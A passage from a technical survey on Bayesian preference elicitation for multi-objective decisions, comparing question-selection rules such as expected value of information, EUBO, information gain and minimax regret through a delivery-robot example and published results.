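
| Plan | Expected utility | Average number of questions | Net value at cost 0.3 | Net value at cost 0.1 |
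|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose B at once | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| "A or C?", then decide | 8 | 1 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| "A or C?", then compare the winner with B | 8.125 | 2 | 7.525 | 7.925 |
| "A or B?", then "B or C?" only if the answer is B | 8.125 | 1.625 | 7.64 | 7.96 |

The myopic rule finds the best plan at a cost of 0.3 but not at 0.1. At the lower cost, it begins with "A or C?" because that question has the higher EVOI, and then always needs a second question to settle whether B is better. Starting with "A or B?" gives the designer a 3/8 chance of finishing after one question. Starting with "A or C?" loses only about 0.04 here, but the example shows that the question with the highest EVOI is not always the best one to ask first.

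Real problems are much harder to solve this way. A belief is a distribution over a continuous space of utility functions, but standard POMDP methods assume a finite number of states, which lets them store the value function as a finite list of linear pieces. There are also infinitely many possible questions. Boutilier uses the standard gamble, which asks whether the person prefers receiving a given outcome for sure to a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst one otherwise, where l can take any value from 0 to 1. Each noisy answer can also split every component of the belief in two, so a belief that starts as one simple distribution may have 2^t components after t answers.

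His solution is to do most of the computation before the conversation begins. The program samples many beliefs, works out the value of asking various questions at each one, and fits a quadratic function to the results for each type of question. During the conversation, it scores questions with these functions and adjusts l by gradient ascent, moving it step by step in whichever direction raises the score. On a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the preparation took more than three hours on a desktop computer of the time, but choosing each question took only hundredths of a second. After the preparation, the two sides of the Bellman equation differed by about 2.5% on average.

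The program still sometimes looped, or kept asking about one outcome after it had enough information to decide. Boutilier attributes this to the rough quadratic approximation. Another likely cause is how he values a question when a belief has several components. He averages the question's values under the separate components and presents the result as exact, but it can be too high. In the robot example, the best decision is worth 8 if the designer knows that w is below 1/2, and also 8 if they know it is above 1/2, but only 7 under an even mixture of the two beliefs. A question with an obvious answer would leave the designer with that mixture, yet averaging would value it as if they knew which half w was in.

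### Questions that are worthless alone and valuable together

The myopic rule can also lead to no questions at all, which is worse than a poor order. Suppose the robot's decision maker is very unreliable, with β = 0.2, so they make a mistake 17% of the time even when A and C differ by the full 8 points. An answer of "A" raises A's expected utility from 6 to 6.95, still below B's 7, and an answer of "C" does the same for C. Neither answer changes the choice, so the EVOI is zero. The other pair questions also have zero EVOI, so the myopic rule selects B without any questions.

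Suppose the designer asks "A or C?" twice, and mistakes in the two answers are independent. The answers have a 58% chance of agreeing, and agreement raises the expected utility of the policy they favour to 7.63. If they disagree, the designer stays with B. Together the two answers are worth about 0.37, even though each is worth nothing alone. If asking each question reduces utility by 0.1, a designer who plans both in advance has a net gain of 0.17.

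Boutilier gives an example in which the same thing happens without any mistakes. Six possible outcomes are arranged in a circle. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities between 0 and 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. For each pair, there is a decision that produces one of its two outcomes at random. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

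Learning that the person likes outcome 6 leaves two possible pairs, 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. The decision for either pair is then worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, so the safe decision is still better. If the person dislikes outcome 6, four pairs remain and the safe decision is better by a wider margin. A question about outcome 5 alone has no value either, for the same reason. But the answers to both questions identify the pair in three of the six cases and raise the utility from 0.75 to 0.95 in each, so together they are worth 0.1. The myopic rule takes the safe decision at once, although a full plan would find the pair in two or three questions.

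The failure depends partly on the type of question. A standard gamble question concerns one outcome at a time, while the choice is between whole decisions. If the designer instead asks the person to compare the decision for outcomes 1 and 2 with the safe one, there is a 1/6 chance of a gain of 0.2, so the EVOI is about 0.033. More generally, if answers are error-free, comparing the current favourite with any option that might be better always has a positive EVOI, because the designer can switch whenever the person prefers the other option. The myopic rule may still stop too early if questions are burdensome.

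An obvious remedy is to look two questions ahead. Boutilier notes that the method of Chajewska, Koller and Parr extends easily to do this, but it requires much more computation. Zintgraf and colleagues' 75 undominated traffic settings give 2,775 possible pair questions. Looking two steps ahead means valuing every second question after each answer to every first one. That is about 15 million combinations, and the traffic expert has to wait while they are evaluated. One-step rules are therefore the usual compromise.

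### The best pair to ask about is the best pair to offer

Even the one-step calculation is slow when there are many options, because the designer has to search through all of them again for each possible answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a way to avoid this. A shopkeeper who shows a customer several products, for example, wants to include one the customer will like and to learn about the customer's tastes from what they pick. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under broad assumptions, the set that is best for the first goal is also a best set for the second, even though the two goals seem to conflict.

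The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) measures how good a pair is as an offer:

EUBO(x, y) = E[ max{u(x), u(y)} ]

EUBO is the utility the decision maker can expect if the designer offers them x and y and they take whichever they prefer. For A and C, the decision maker takes A when w is above 1/2 and C otherwise, so EUBO is 8. For A and B, it is 3/8 × 8.5 + 5/8 × 7 = 7.5625.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives a full proof, which rests on two comparisons between a pair's value as an offer and its value as a question. Both comparisons assume error-free answers.

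Asking a person to choose between two options is worth at least as much as simply giving them the one they pick, because the designer can always recommend that option after hearing the answer and may find a better one. The question "A or B?" has a value after asking of 7.875, compared with an EUBO of 7.5625, because the designer can recommend C if the person answers "B".

In the other direction, any question has a best recommendation after each answer. For "A or B?" these are A and C. If the person chooses directly between those two policies, they will do at least as well as if the designer assigned one based on their answer to the original question. The EUBO of A and C is 8, which is at least 7.875.

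No question can therefore be worth more than the best offer. The best offer is worth at least as much when used as a question, so its value is the same in both roles and no other question is worth more. In the robot example, the best pair is A and C, which is worth 8 both ways. The designer can therefore search for the highest EUBO without working out what they would recommend after each answer.

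The equivalence applies only to the best pair, and EUBO does not reliably rank the others. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five products, two features and a weight that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Of the ten possible pairs, one has the lowest EUBO (0.507) but the second-highest value after asking (0.673, just below the best pair's 0.674). Neither product in that pair is attractive, but the person's choice between them is informative. A designer who has to pick from a short list of permitted questions should therefore calculate EVOI rather than EUBO.

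Designers sometimes ask people to compare outcomes that no policy can achieve, hoping to learn more. The proof also shows that this cannot help when answers are error-free and only one question is left, because some pair of real options always does at least as well. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this result useful in practice because behavioural researchers often criticise questions about imaginary products.

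### Building a set one option at a time

The two options with the highest individual expected utilities usually don't make the best pair. In the robot example, B has the highest expected utility but is not in the best pair. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with four laptops and two equally likely kinds of customer, one who cares only about processor speed and one who cares only about battery life. The two balanced laptops have the highest expected utility, 0.55 each, but offering both gives only 0.6. Offering the two extreme laptops gives 1.0, because each customer finds exactly what they want.

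Checking every combination soon becomes impractical for larger sets, since there are more than 1.2 million ways to choose four of the 75 traffic settings. A greedy algorithm starts with the best single option, adds whichever option raises the expected utility of the set most, and repeats, so it needs only 294 checks to choose four. It works well because the expected utility of a set is submodular, meaning that adding an option to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Viappiani and Boutilier use this property to find good questions quickly.

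By a standard theorem, if a function is submodular, never negative and never reduced by adding an option, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. By the equivalence, the same guarantee applies to the value of the set as a question. It is weaker than it sounds, because it covers the total utility and not the improvement from asking. In the robot example, 63% of 8 is about 5.1, and the designer can get 7 without asking anything. The algorithm does much better than this bound. It picks B and then A (or C, which is just as good), and asking "A or B?" gains 0.875 of the possible 1.0.

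Viappiani and Boutilier also propose a local search called query iteration, which starts with any set, finds the best recommendation after each possible answer, and makes those recommendations the new set. Starting from A and B, it reaches A and C in one step and stays there. With error-free answers, the value of the set never falls from one step to the next. But the search may not find the best set, because it can get stuck at others that lead back to themselves, such as the set containing only B.

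### How mistakes affect the result

People may pick the wrong option from a set, so the best set to offer may not be the best question to ask. The loss from such mistakes is limited, because people rarely choose the worse of two options when they differ greatly, and choosing it hardly matters when they are nearly equal. Viappiani and Boutilier show that under the logistic model the expected loss from a pair is at most 0.279/β, reached when the person has about a 22% chance of choosing wrongly. The best set to offer is therefore at most this much worse, as a question, than the best question.

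For β = 0.5 the limit is 0.56. The actual loss for A and C is 0.37, the difference between 8 and 7.63. The limit grows slowly with the number of options, to 0.46/β for three and 0.60/β for four. Viappiani and Boutilier also examine a simpler model, in which each option other than the favourite has the same small chance of being picked by mistake. The equivalence then holds exactly, as long as the designer may also choose a smaller set. The designer needs that choice because adding a poor option to a set adds another option that could be picked by mistake.

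Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, extend the result to settings with infinitely many possible outcome vectors, and give EUBO its name. Their Theorem 1 states that when people make no mistakes, any pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest EVOI. Theorem 2 covers the probit model, with λ as the size of the random errors (the σ of Zintgraf and colleagues). If (y₁, y₂) is the pair with the highest EUBO, then

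EVOI with mistakes(y₁, y₂) ≥ best EVOI without mistakes − λC

where C = e^(−1/2)/√2, or about 0.43.

A λ of 2.4 roughly matches β = 0.5 in the robot example. The penalty is then 1.03, which exceeds the error-free EVOI of 1.0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the question has any value. The true EVOI of "A or C?" at that noise level is about 0.65. Most of the gap between this value and the bound comes from a loose step in the proof. A probit chooser's largest possible loss on a pair is about 0.24λ, so the same argument works with C = 0.24 and guarantees an EVOI of at least 0.42. EUBO is therefore safer than the published bound suggests, but a designer who expects frequent mistakes should still calculate the EVOI of the chosen question before asking it, because EUBO doesn't show when to stop asking.

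### Searching large sets of options

When the belief is a Gaussian process, Lin and colleagues can write EUBO as a formula. Let Δ be the difference between the mean utilities of the two options, m₂ the mean utility of the second, and s the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities. Then

EUBO = m₂ + ΔΦ(Δ/s) + sφ(Δ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. If we replace the uniform belief about w by a normal one with the same mean and variance, the formula gives 7.84 for A and C and 7.51 for A and B, close to the exact 8 and 7.5625.

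The formula also shows which pairs make good questions. EUBO rises with the mean utilities and with s, and s is large when whatever the designer does not know affects the two options' utilities in opposite directions. A and C each have a mean utility of only 6, but a higher w makes A better and C worse, so the difference between them is very uncertain. Two fast, careless policies might each have an uncertain utility, but their utilities would rise and fall together, so the answer would be of little use.

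When settings are continuous, such as a robot's top speed and braking distance, a designer cannot list every pair of designs to compare. Since EUBO is a smooth function of the settings, an optimiser can start from several random pairs and follow the gradient uphill. This still requires knowing what outcome each design produces. When only a few designs can be evaluated, Lin and colleagues draw one plausible version of the unknown outcomes from a statistical model and find the pair with the highest EUBO under that version. They draw a new version for each question, so the comparisons concentrate on outcomes that are probably achievable.

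*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to questions with q options, from which the person picks a favourite. With more than two options there is no simple formula, so the program draws a fixed collection of utility functions from the belief, finds the utility of the best option under each one, and averages these utilities. Because the collection stays the same while the program adjusts the options, the average is a deterministic function that a gradient method can maximise.

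This took 7 to 12 seconds per question on their test problems. People in pilot studies by Lin and colleagues needed about 8 to 13 seconds to answer a pair question, so the wait would be noticeable but not prohibitive. Astudillo and colleagues suggest preparing a follow-up for each possible answer while the person is still thinking.

The qEUBO paper compares its rule with several others, including qEI, which designers often borrow from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. qEI scores a set by how far its best option might exceed the highest expected utility among the options already shown. This makes sense when the designer can measure utility directly, because there is no need to measure a well-understood favourite again. But it causes a problem with comparisons. If the designer already knows the favourite's utility precisely, including it adds nothing to the score, so qEI leaves it out. The answers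 then show how new options compare with one another but not whether any of them beats the favourite. qEUBO counts the favourite's full utility, so it keeps the favourite in the question when that is the most useful comparison.

Astudillo and colleagues prove that this difference can be permanent. For pair questions about a finite set of options, and under some technical conditions, the expected regret of qEUBO's recommendation after n questions falls to zero faster than 1/n. On some problems that meet the same conditions, the regret of qEI never falls below a fixed positive level. The result is reassuring about long conversations, but it does not show how well either rule does after the ten or twenty questions that most people would tolerate.

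In simulations with noisy answers, each rule chose 150 questions after an initial random set. With pair questions, qEUBO had the lowest regret on five of six problems, all but the design of a car cab. One problem used sushi preferences collected from real people, and another, animating fire, used a model fitted to 100 human comparisons as the simulated decision maker. qEI was often about as good early on and fell behind later, as the theory predicts. Regret fell faster per question with four options than with two, and going from four to six helped less. But each question counted as one however many options it offered, as in Zintgraf and colleagues' simulations, so the results do not show that larger sets save effort.

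## Choosing questions by information gain or by regret

Calculating the expected value of information (EVOI) of every candidate question is slow, but there are faster rules that require less computation. Some pick the question that reveals the most about the weights. Others ask the decision maker to compare the current choice with the alternative that could outperform it by the most.

### Information gain

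Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit when both replies are equally likely and 0 when the reply is certain. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief about w.

Calculating this directly takes a trial update of the belief for each possible answer to each question. For the 2,775 possible pairs of Amsterdam traffic settings, that means 5,550 updates before the system can ask anything. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid the updates by using a symmetry. The answer tells the designer exactly as much about the weights as the weights would tell them about the answer, so

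information gain = H(answer) − E_w[ H(answer | w) ]

where H is entropy. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the designer knew w, because people make mistakes. Both terms need only the current belief. Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), because the gain is largest when different plausible weights confidently predict different answers.

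In the delivery robot example, with the uniform belief and β = 0.5, the answer to "A or C?" has an entropy of 1 bit. If w were known, 0.55 bits would remain, so the gain is 0.45 bits. The answer to "A or B?" has nearly as much entropy, 0.97 bits, but 0.80 bits of that comes from the person's own mistakes, and the gain is only 0.18 bits. A rule based only on the entropy of the answer would therefore score the two questions almost equally.

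Query by committee is a rougher way to measure disagreement. The program draws several weights from the belief, predicts the answer under each, and asks the question on which the predictions split most evenly. This method ignores how confident each prediction is. If the designer compares B with a near-copy at (7.1, 6.9), half the weights favour each option, just as with "A or C?". But the utilities never differ by more than 0.1, so the reply is nearly random whatever w is, and the information gain is below 0.001 bits. Houlsby and colleagues found that committee voting did badly for this reason on an artificial data set with a block of noisy points.

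These rules are popular largely because they are easy to compute. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) notes that a program can score every candidate question in parallel by either information gain or disagreement. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* uses BALD to learn the weights on objectives. Neither information gain nor disagreement requires a list of the available policies or any statement of how the designer will use the answer.

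### A full bit that is worth nothing

That independence from the decision is also the main weakness of information gain. Suppose the decision maker never makes mistakes and has said "A over C", so w is uniform between 0.5 and 1 and A has an expected utility of 8. The designer considers asking which of two hypothetical outcomes is better, (5, 8) or (6, 5). Their utilities are 8 − 3w and 5 + w, which are equal at w = 0.75. The answer would halve the remaining range of w, yielding one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can yield.

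If the person prefers (6, 5), w is above 0.75 and A's expected utility rises to 9. If they prefer (5, 8), w is between 0.5 and 0.75 and A's expected utility falls to 7, the same as B's. The designer has no reason to switch from A in either case, so the EVOI is zero. Asking "A or B?" yields 0.81 bits, because the answer is "A" three times out of four, but its EVOI is 0.125. A designer who chooses questions by information gain would therefore ask about (6, 5) and (5, 8), even though the answer cannot improve the decision.

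The extra bit doesn't make the next question more valuable either. Asking "A or B?" afterwards is still worth 0.125 on average, the same as before. Information gain also doesn't indicate when to stop. Once w is known to be above 0.75, A is certainly the best of the three policies, but a question about another pair of hypothetical outcomes could split the remaining range at 0.875 and provide one more bit.

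The damage is smaller when the questions concern outcomes that a policy could plausibly achieve. Lin and colleagues compared BALD with EUBO in simulations on four design problems, where the simulated person gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. When the questions were limited to plausible outcomes, BALD's designs were only slightly worse than EUBO's. Both rules tended to give worse results when they searched the whole box between the lowest and highest value of each objective. So a designer may gain as much by restricting the outcomes in the questions as by changing the rule that scores the questions.

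### When the weights themselves are the goal

Information gain makes more sense if the set of policies is not settled. Suppose engineers finish a new policy, E = (9, 5), after the questioning has ended. E has a utility of 5 + 4w and beats A whenever w is below 0.75. The question about (5, 8) and (6, 5) was useless for the original decision, but the designer can now use its answer to choose between A and E. That answer is worth 0.25, while the answer to "A or B?" is worth only 0.19.

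The outcomes that a system for allocating donor hearts can achieve change with the patients, the supply of organs and clinical practice. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to learn accurately how people weight six objectives, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list, by asking them to compare hypothetical results. Their program tracks the set of weights consistent with the answers and first picks questions that cut through the centre of this set. With a uniform belief over the weights and error-free answers, shrinking the set's volume is equivalent to reducing entropy. A second stage continues until the weights are known to within a chosen tolerance. This bounds the error in utility for any normalised outcome, whichever policies are available.

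Learned weights are also easier to audit than a single recommendation. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each of their 26 participants ten extra random questions, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the replies, or 80.0% when replies of "too close to call" were excluded. Learning the weights took about 40 questions per person, and as many as 74. The results exclude people who gave up, on average after about eight questions.

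The weights were averaged across participants and used to train an allocation policy. In a simulation of April to December 2019, this policy achieved 95% of the utility of an optimiser with perfect hindsight, against 66% for the current US policy. A simple policy that used none of the participants' answers, and always chose the patient predicted to gain the most life years, achieved 92%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing the weights precisely. An EVOI calculation with a rough belief might have shown this much earlier, although it would not have produced weights that people could inspect or reuse.

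Information gain also suits the aim of predicting every possible answer. On a range of classification tasks, Houlsby and colleagues counted how many examples each method needed to come close to its best accuracy. The nearest competitor to BALD, their information-gain method, directly minimised the expected errors. It needed a median of 1.4 more examples than BALD and far more computing time. A designer who only has to choose one policy does not need to predict every answer accurately.

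### Minimax regret

Minimax regret also focuses on the decision but doesn't use probabilities. The designer looks for the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over W, the set of weights consistent with the answers so far. This takes three steps.

1. The pairwise regret of x against y is the most that the decision maker could lose by getting x instead of y: R(x, y) = max over w in W of [u_w(y) − u_w(x)].
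2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any rival.
3. The designer chooses the policy whose maximum regret is smallest.

Before any questions, W runs from 0 to 1 and the robot's policies compare as follows.

| Choice | Worst loss against A | Worst loss against B | Worst loss against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

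The designer chooses B, which guarantees a loss of at most 3. To lower this bound, they ask the decision maker to compare B with the option that could beat it by the most, a rule known as the current solution strategy. A and C tie here, so suppose the designer asks "A or B?". If the answer is "A", then w is at least 5/8, neither B nor C can be better than A, and the designer stops. If the answer is "B", C now has the smallest maximum regret, 2, and either A or B could beat it by that much. Either answer to "B or C?" then identifies the best option.

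This same sequence gave the highest net value at a cost of 0.1 per question, although the rule uses neither a belief nor a cost. After "A over C", the rule chooses A, whose maximum regret is 1, and asks "A or B?", so it also avoids the worthless one-bit question.

Because the rule ignores probabilities, it makes the designer keep asking about a large loss however unlikely it is. Mistaken answers are a more serious problem. Someone with w = 0.7 and β = 0.5 has a 43% chance of answering "B" to "A or B?", after which the designer chooses C, believing that the loss is at most 2 when it is actually 3.2. The guarantee also covers only the policies on the list. If w is at least 5/8, A has a maximum regret of zero among the original three policies, but 0.5 once E is available.

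### Expected regret with millions of alternatives

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, keep the idea of a challenger but replace the worst-case weights with an average over a belief. The pairwise expected regret is

PER(x, y) = E[ max{0, u(y) − u(x)} ]

The designer chooses the policy whose maximum pairwise expected regret (PER) against any rival is smallest, asks the person to compare it with the rival that gives that maximum, and updates the belief about the weights by Bayes' rule. A wrong answer now shifts the belief without permanently excluding any weight.

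For the robot, B has a PER of 0.5625 against both A and C, while A and C each have a PER of 2 against the other. The designer therefore starts from B and asks, for example, "A or B?". Because EUBO(x, y) equals the expected utility of x plus PER(x, y), this rule amounts to maximising EUBO with one option fixed at the current choice. Judging by the EVOI of "A or B?" and "A or C?", that restriction loses little of a question's potential value when answers are error-free, but most of it at β = 0.5.

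B's PER of 0.5625 is also half its true expected regret of 1.125, because PER measures regret against one rival at a time and the decision maker might prefer either A or C. A designer who stops asking questions when PER is low would underestimate the expected loss by reading it from this figure.

The main achievement of Bourdache and colleagues is to apply the rule when nobody can list the options. Their test problem is a knapsack with 100 items and five objectives, which has about 2⁹⁹ feasible selections, several million of them Pareto-optimal. Comparing all the pairs is impossible. Instead, the program draws 100 weight vectors from the belief, groups them into 20 clusters, and alternates between two optimisation problems:

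- It finds the selection with the smallest maximum expected regret against a short list of challengers.
- It searches all feasible selections for the strongest challenger to that choice and adds it to the list.

When the strongest challenger is already on the list, no other selection could cause more regret, and the program has its next question. Each search is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is one reason to assume linear utility, since solvers often do not support nonlinear functions, as *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) points out.

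Bourdache and colleagues tested a Bayesian method on 50 random knapsack problems, with at most 15 questions each and about 4 seconds between questions. They scored each recommendation by its utility as a share of the best possible. The average final score was at least 0.98 when none or 16% of the simulated person's answers were wrong, and at least 0.96 when 24% were wrong. At the highest error rate, they also tested a minimax-regret method that assumes error-free answers. It asked fewer questions, but its score never exceeded 0.94 and was 0.9 or lower on three-quarters of the problems. The Bayesian method scored at least 0.95 on three-quarters of the problems from the sixth question onwards.

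This is good evidence that allowing for mistakes matters more than finishing quickly. But the simulated errors followed the same model the program used for its updates, and each simulated person cared about only one of the five objectives. The program did less well on a problem of assigning 50 agents to five resources, where the average score settled around 0.86 in the worst case.

### Combining disagreement with quality

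In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) object that even a few seconds per question is too slow for hard problems. They choose questions from a pool of 10,000 random solutions prepared in advance. The solutions may break some constraints as long as a person can still compare them sensibly. A solver then uses the learned weights to build the final, valid solution.

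Their method fits 25 sets of weights by maximum likelihood, each from a different random starting point, and measures how far they disagree. Each solution gets the score

(1 − γ) × average predicted utility + γ × disagreement

with γ = 1/t at question t. The first question depends only on disagreement, but by the tenth the predicted utility has 90% of the weight. To avoid near-identical pairs, the program usually groups the pool into clusters and takes the highest-scoring solution from each of two random clusters.

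They compared the method with two earlier ones on simulated decision makers. SetMargin treats each answer as a constraint and searches for the weights that satisfy all of them by the widest margin. Choice Perceptron moves the weights towards the preferred option by the same proportion after every answer, even one it had predicted correctly. The tasks were to configure a PC and to solve a prize-collecting travelling salesperson problem, in which a driver chooses which of ten stops to visit and incurs a penalty for each one missed.

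| Task | Method | Regret after 100 rounds | Questions to reach 10% regret | Satisfied decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Defresne and colleagues | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| PC | SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% |
| PC | Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
| Routes | Defresne and colleagues | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |
| Routes | Choice Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |

A decision maker counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between the final solution and the best one. The new method also selects questions much faster than Choice Perceptron. With 20 stops, it took 0.004 seconds to select a question, while Choice Perceptron took 52 seconds. With 100 stops, Choice Perceptron had not finished after five minutes.

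On the PC task, choosing questions by disagreement alone gave a regret of 8.0% and satisfied 45% of the decision makers. Choosing them by predicted utility alone gave a regret of 2.7% and satisfied 60%, so learning about options the person might want helped more than reducing uncertainty where it was greatest.

One reason may be that the rule measures disagreement about single solutions. If one fitted model weights speed and care at 1 and 1 and another weights them at 2 and 2, their utilities differ for every policy, but they rank the policies identically. Defresne and colleagues suggest that scoring whole pairs might work better.

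The low regret on routes probably overstates how well the method works, because the simulated drivers gave all five objectives similar weights and the method's starting weights are also equal on average. Most customers would not answer 50 questions to configure a PC.

### What BPE4MOO tests

*Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) describes BPE4MOO, a program for finding a preferred solution on a Pareto front. The program models the user's utility function as a Gaussian process and asks the user to compare the pair of achievable outcomes with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO). It does not choose questions by information gain or minimax regret, and regret is used only to measure the method's success.

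The experiments used four problems with three to nine objectives. Each simulated decision maker answered 12 to 30 random questions and then 50 chosen ones. Asking during optimisation beat asking about a precomputed front on every problem except the one with three objectives, where the front was easy to approximate. Mistaken answers slowed progress but did not stop it. Offering a final menu of 4 or 16 solutions generally reduced regret, especially after few questions or noisy answers.

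Huber and colleagues compared BPE4MOO mainly with its own variants, all of which used EUBO to choose questions. The experiments therefore support asking during the search, but they don't show that EUBO is better than the other rules.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Assumptions | Computation per question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | A belief and an answer model | Two averages over the current belief | Asks about differences that affect no decision, with no natural stopping point |
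| Disagreement among fitted models | Models that differ where evidence is weak | A variance for each option | Favours poor options whose utility is uncertain |
| Minimax regret | Error-free answers and a fixed set of policies | A worst case for each pair of policies | One mistake can exclude the true weights |
| Minimax expected regret | A belief, an answer model and a fixed set of policies | Repeated searches for a stronger challenger | Keeps the current choice in the question when another pair would be more useful |

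A designer can use information gain to select a question and then calculate the EVOI of that question alone. This needs one search for the best policy for each possible answer, instead of thousands of searches. In the robot example, it would show that the one-bit question has an EVOI of zero before the decision maker had to answer it. If the EVOI is zero, the designer should try other candidates before stopping, since "A or B?" still had an EVOI of 0.125.

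## Splitting a budget between questions and evaluations

When questions and evaluations share a budget of money or time, the designer has to decide which to spend it on next. Ungredda and Branke (2023), in *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, extend the idea behind EVOI to both. At every step, their program estimates how much each possible question or evaluation would raise the expected utility of the final choice, divides this gain by the money or time required, and selects the option with the highest ratio.

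### One budget and two costs

Let G be the highest expected utility that any design offers, given the evaluations and answers so far. If an evaluation costs c_f and a question costs c_s, the two values are

value of evaluating design x = E[ G after the evaluation − G now ] / c_f

value of asking about outcomes y and y′ = E[ G after the answer − G now ] / c_s

The numerator for a question is its EVOI. Researchers in Bayesian optimisation call the numerator for an evaluation the knowledge gradient.

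The evaluation is harder to value, because its result could be any outcome vector. The program draws 50 plausible results from its statistical models of the objectives. For each one, it updates the models and searches again for the best design, and it then averages the gains. A question has only two possible answers, so it needs only two searches. For questions, the program uses only pairs of outcomes it has already measured, because a predicted outcome might turn out to be unachievable.

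This continues until the budget runs out. The program then recommends the single design with the highest expected utility. Ungredda and Branke don't let the decision maker choose from several designs at the end, because they argue that this choice is also elicitation and should come out of the budget.

Suppose the engineers in the delivery robot example can give A another training run, which would certainly raise it from (10, 2) to (12, 2) on a speed scale extended past 10. Its utility would then be 2 + 10w. The run uses 5 units of the budget and a question uses 1. The belief about w is uniform, and answers are error-free.

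| Answers so far | Best question | Gain | Gain per unit | Gain from training A | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "A or C?" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A over C" | "A or B?" | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| "C over A" | "B or C?" | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

Before any question, the improved A has an expected utility of 7, which equals B's, so the training run would not help. If the answer is "A over C", w averages 0.75 and the run raises A's expected utility from 8 to 9.5. The controller therefore asks "A or C?" and trains A only if the answer is "A". This plan has an expected utility of 8.75 and needs the run only half the time.

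### Actions that are worth more together

In this example, the question alone is worth 1.0 and the run alone is worth 0, but the plan that combines them is worth 1.75. The two actions are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. A one-step rule cannot take this into account, just as it cannot for a series of questions.

This did no harm above, because the question was valuable enough for the controller to ask it first. But when the designer cannot ask first, a one-step rule undervalues early training. If the decision maker is away for a week and the training computer is idle, the rule gives the run a value of zero, so the designer has no reason to start it. Yet if the designer will ask "A or C?" next week anyway, the run raises the expected utility after that answer from 8 to 8.75.

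The rule can also undervalue both actions at once. With a very unreliable decision maker (β = 0.2), the EVOI calculation showed that no single question has any value, and the run alone has none either. If the designer does both, an answer of "A" raises the improved A's expected utility to 8.19, while an answer of "C" leaves the designer with B at 7. The average gain is 0.59, but the controller cannot detect it. When the two values are equal, Ungredda and Branke's program asks a question, but here all the questions are also tied at zero.

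Exact zeros are less common when the designer is unsure what an evaluation will show, since almost any design might turn out better than expected. But the bias remains, because the program still scores each possible result using the current, vague belief about the weights.

### Dividing by the cost or subtracting it

The stopping rule for questions subtracted a cost in units of utility from the EVOI. This controller divides by the cost instead, so the costs of questions and evaluations only need to be in the same unit, such as euros or hours.

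In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) divide an action's gain by its cost because a fixed budget should earn as much utility as possible per unit spent. Subtracting cost from gain can favour an expensive action with a poor return. Suppose a designer has 5 units to spend on either five small runs, which cost 1 unit and add 0.4 utility each, or one large run, which costs 5 and adds 1.5. If each unit of cost counts as 0.1 utility, subtraction gives 0.3 for a small run and 1.0 for the large one, so the designer chooses the large run and gains 1.5 instead of 2.0. If each unit counts as 0.3, subtraction gives 0.1 and 0, and the designer chooses the small runs. Subtraction works if this conversion rate reflects what the rest of the budget could achieve, but the designer rarely knows that in advance.

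Dividing an action's value by the budget it uses can also mislead when the action needs a large share of the budget. Take β = 0.5 and suppose the decision maker has once said "A over C". Asking the same question again is worth about 0.24, and the training run is worth 1.41. If the run now uses 8 units, its value per unit is 0.18, so the controller asks the question. With a budget of exactly 8, too little then remains for the run. Even complete knowledge of w would add only about 0.5, so the controller loses most of the available gain by asking first. A designer can guard against this by comparing a few complete plans once the budget covers only one or two more evaluations.

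Dividing value by cost also doesn't show when to stop, so the controller spends the whole budget even if the best remaining action is worth almost nothing. If unspent money has other uses, the designer still needs to decide how much utility a unit of money is worth, and should stop when the highest value per unit falls below that amount.

### How much the timing matters

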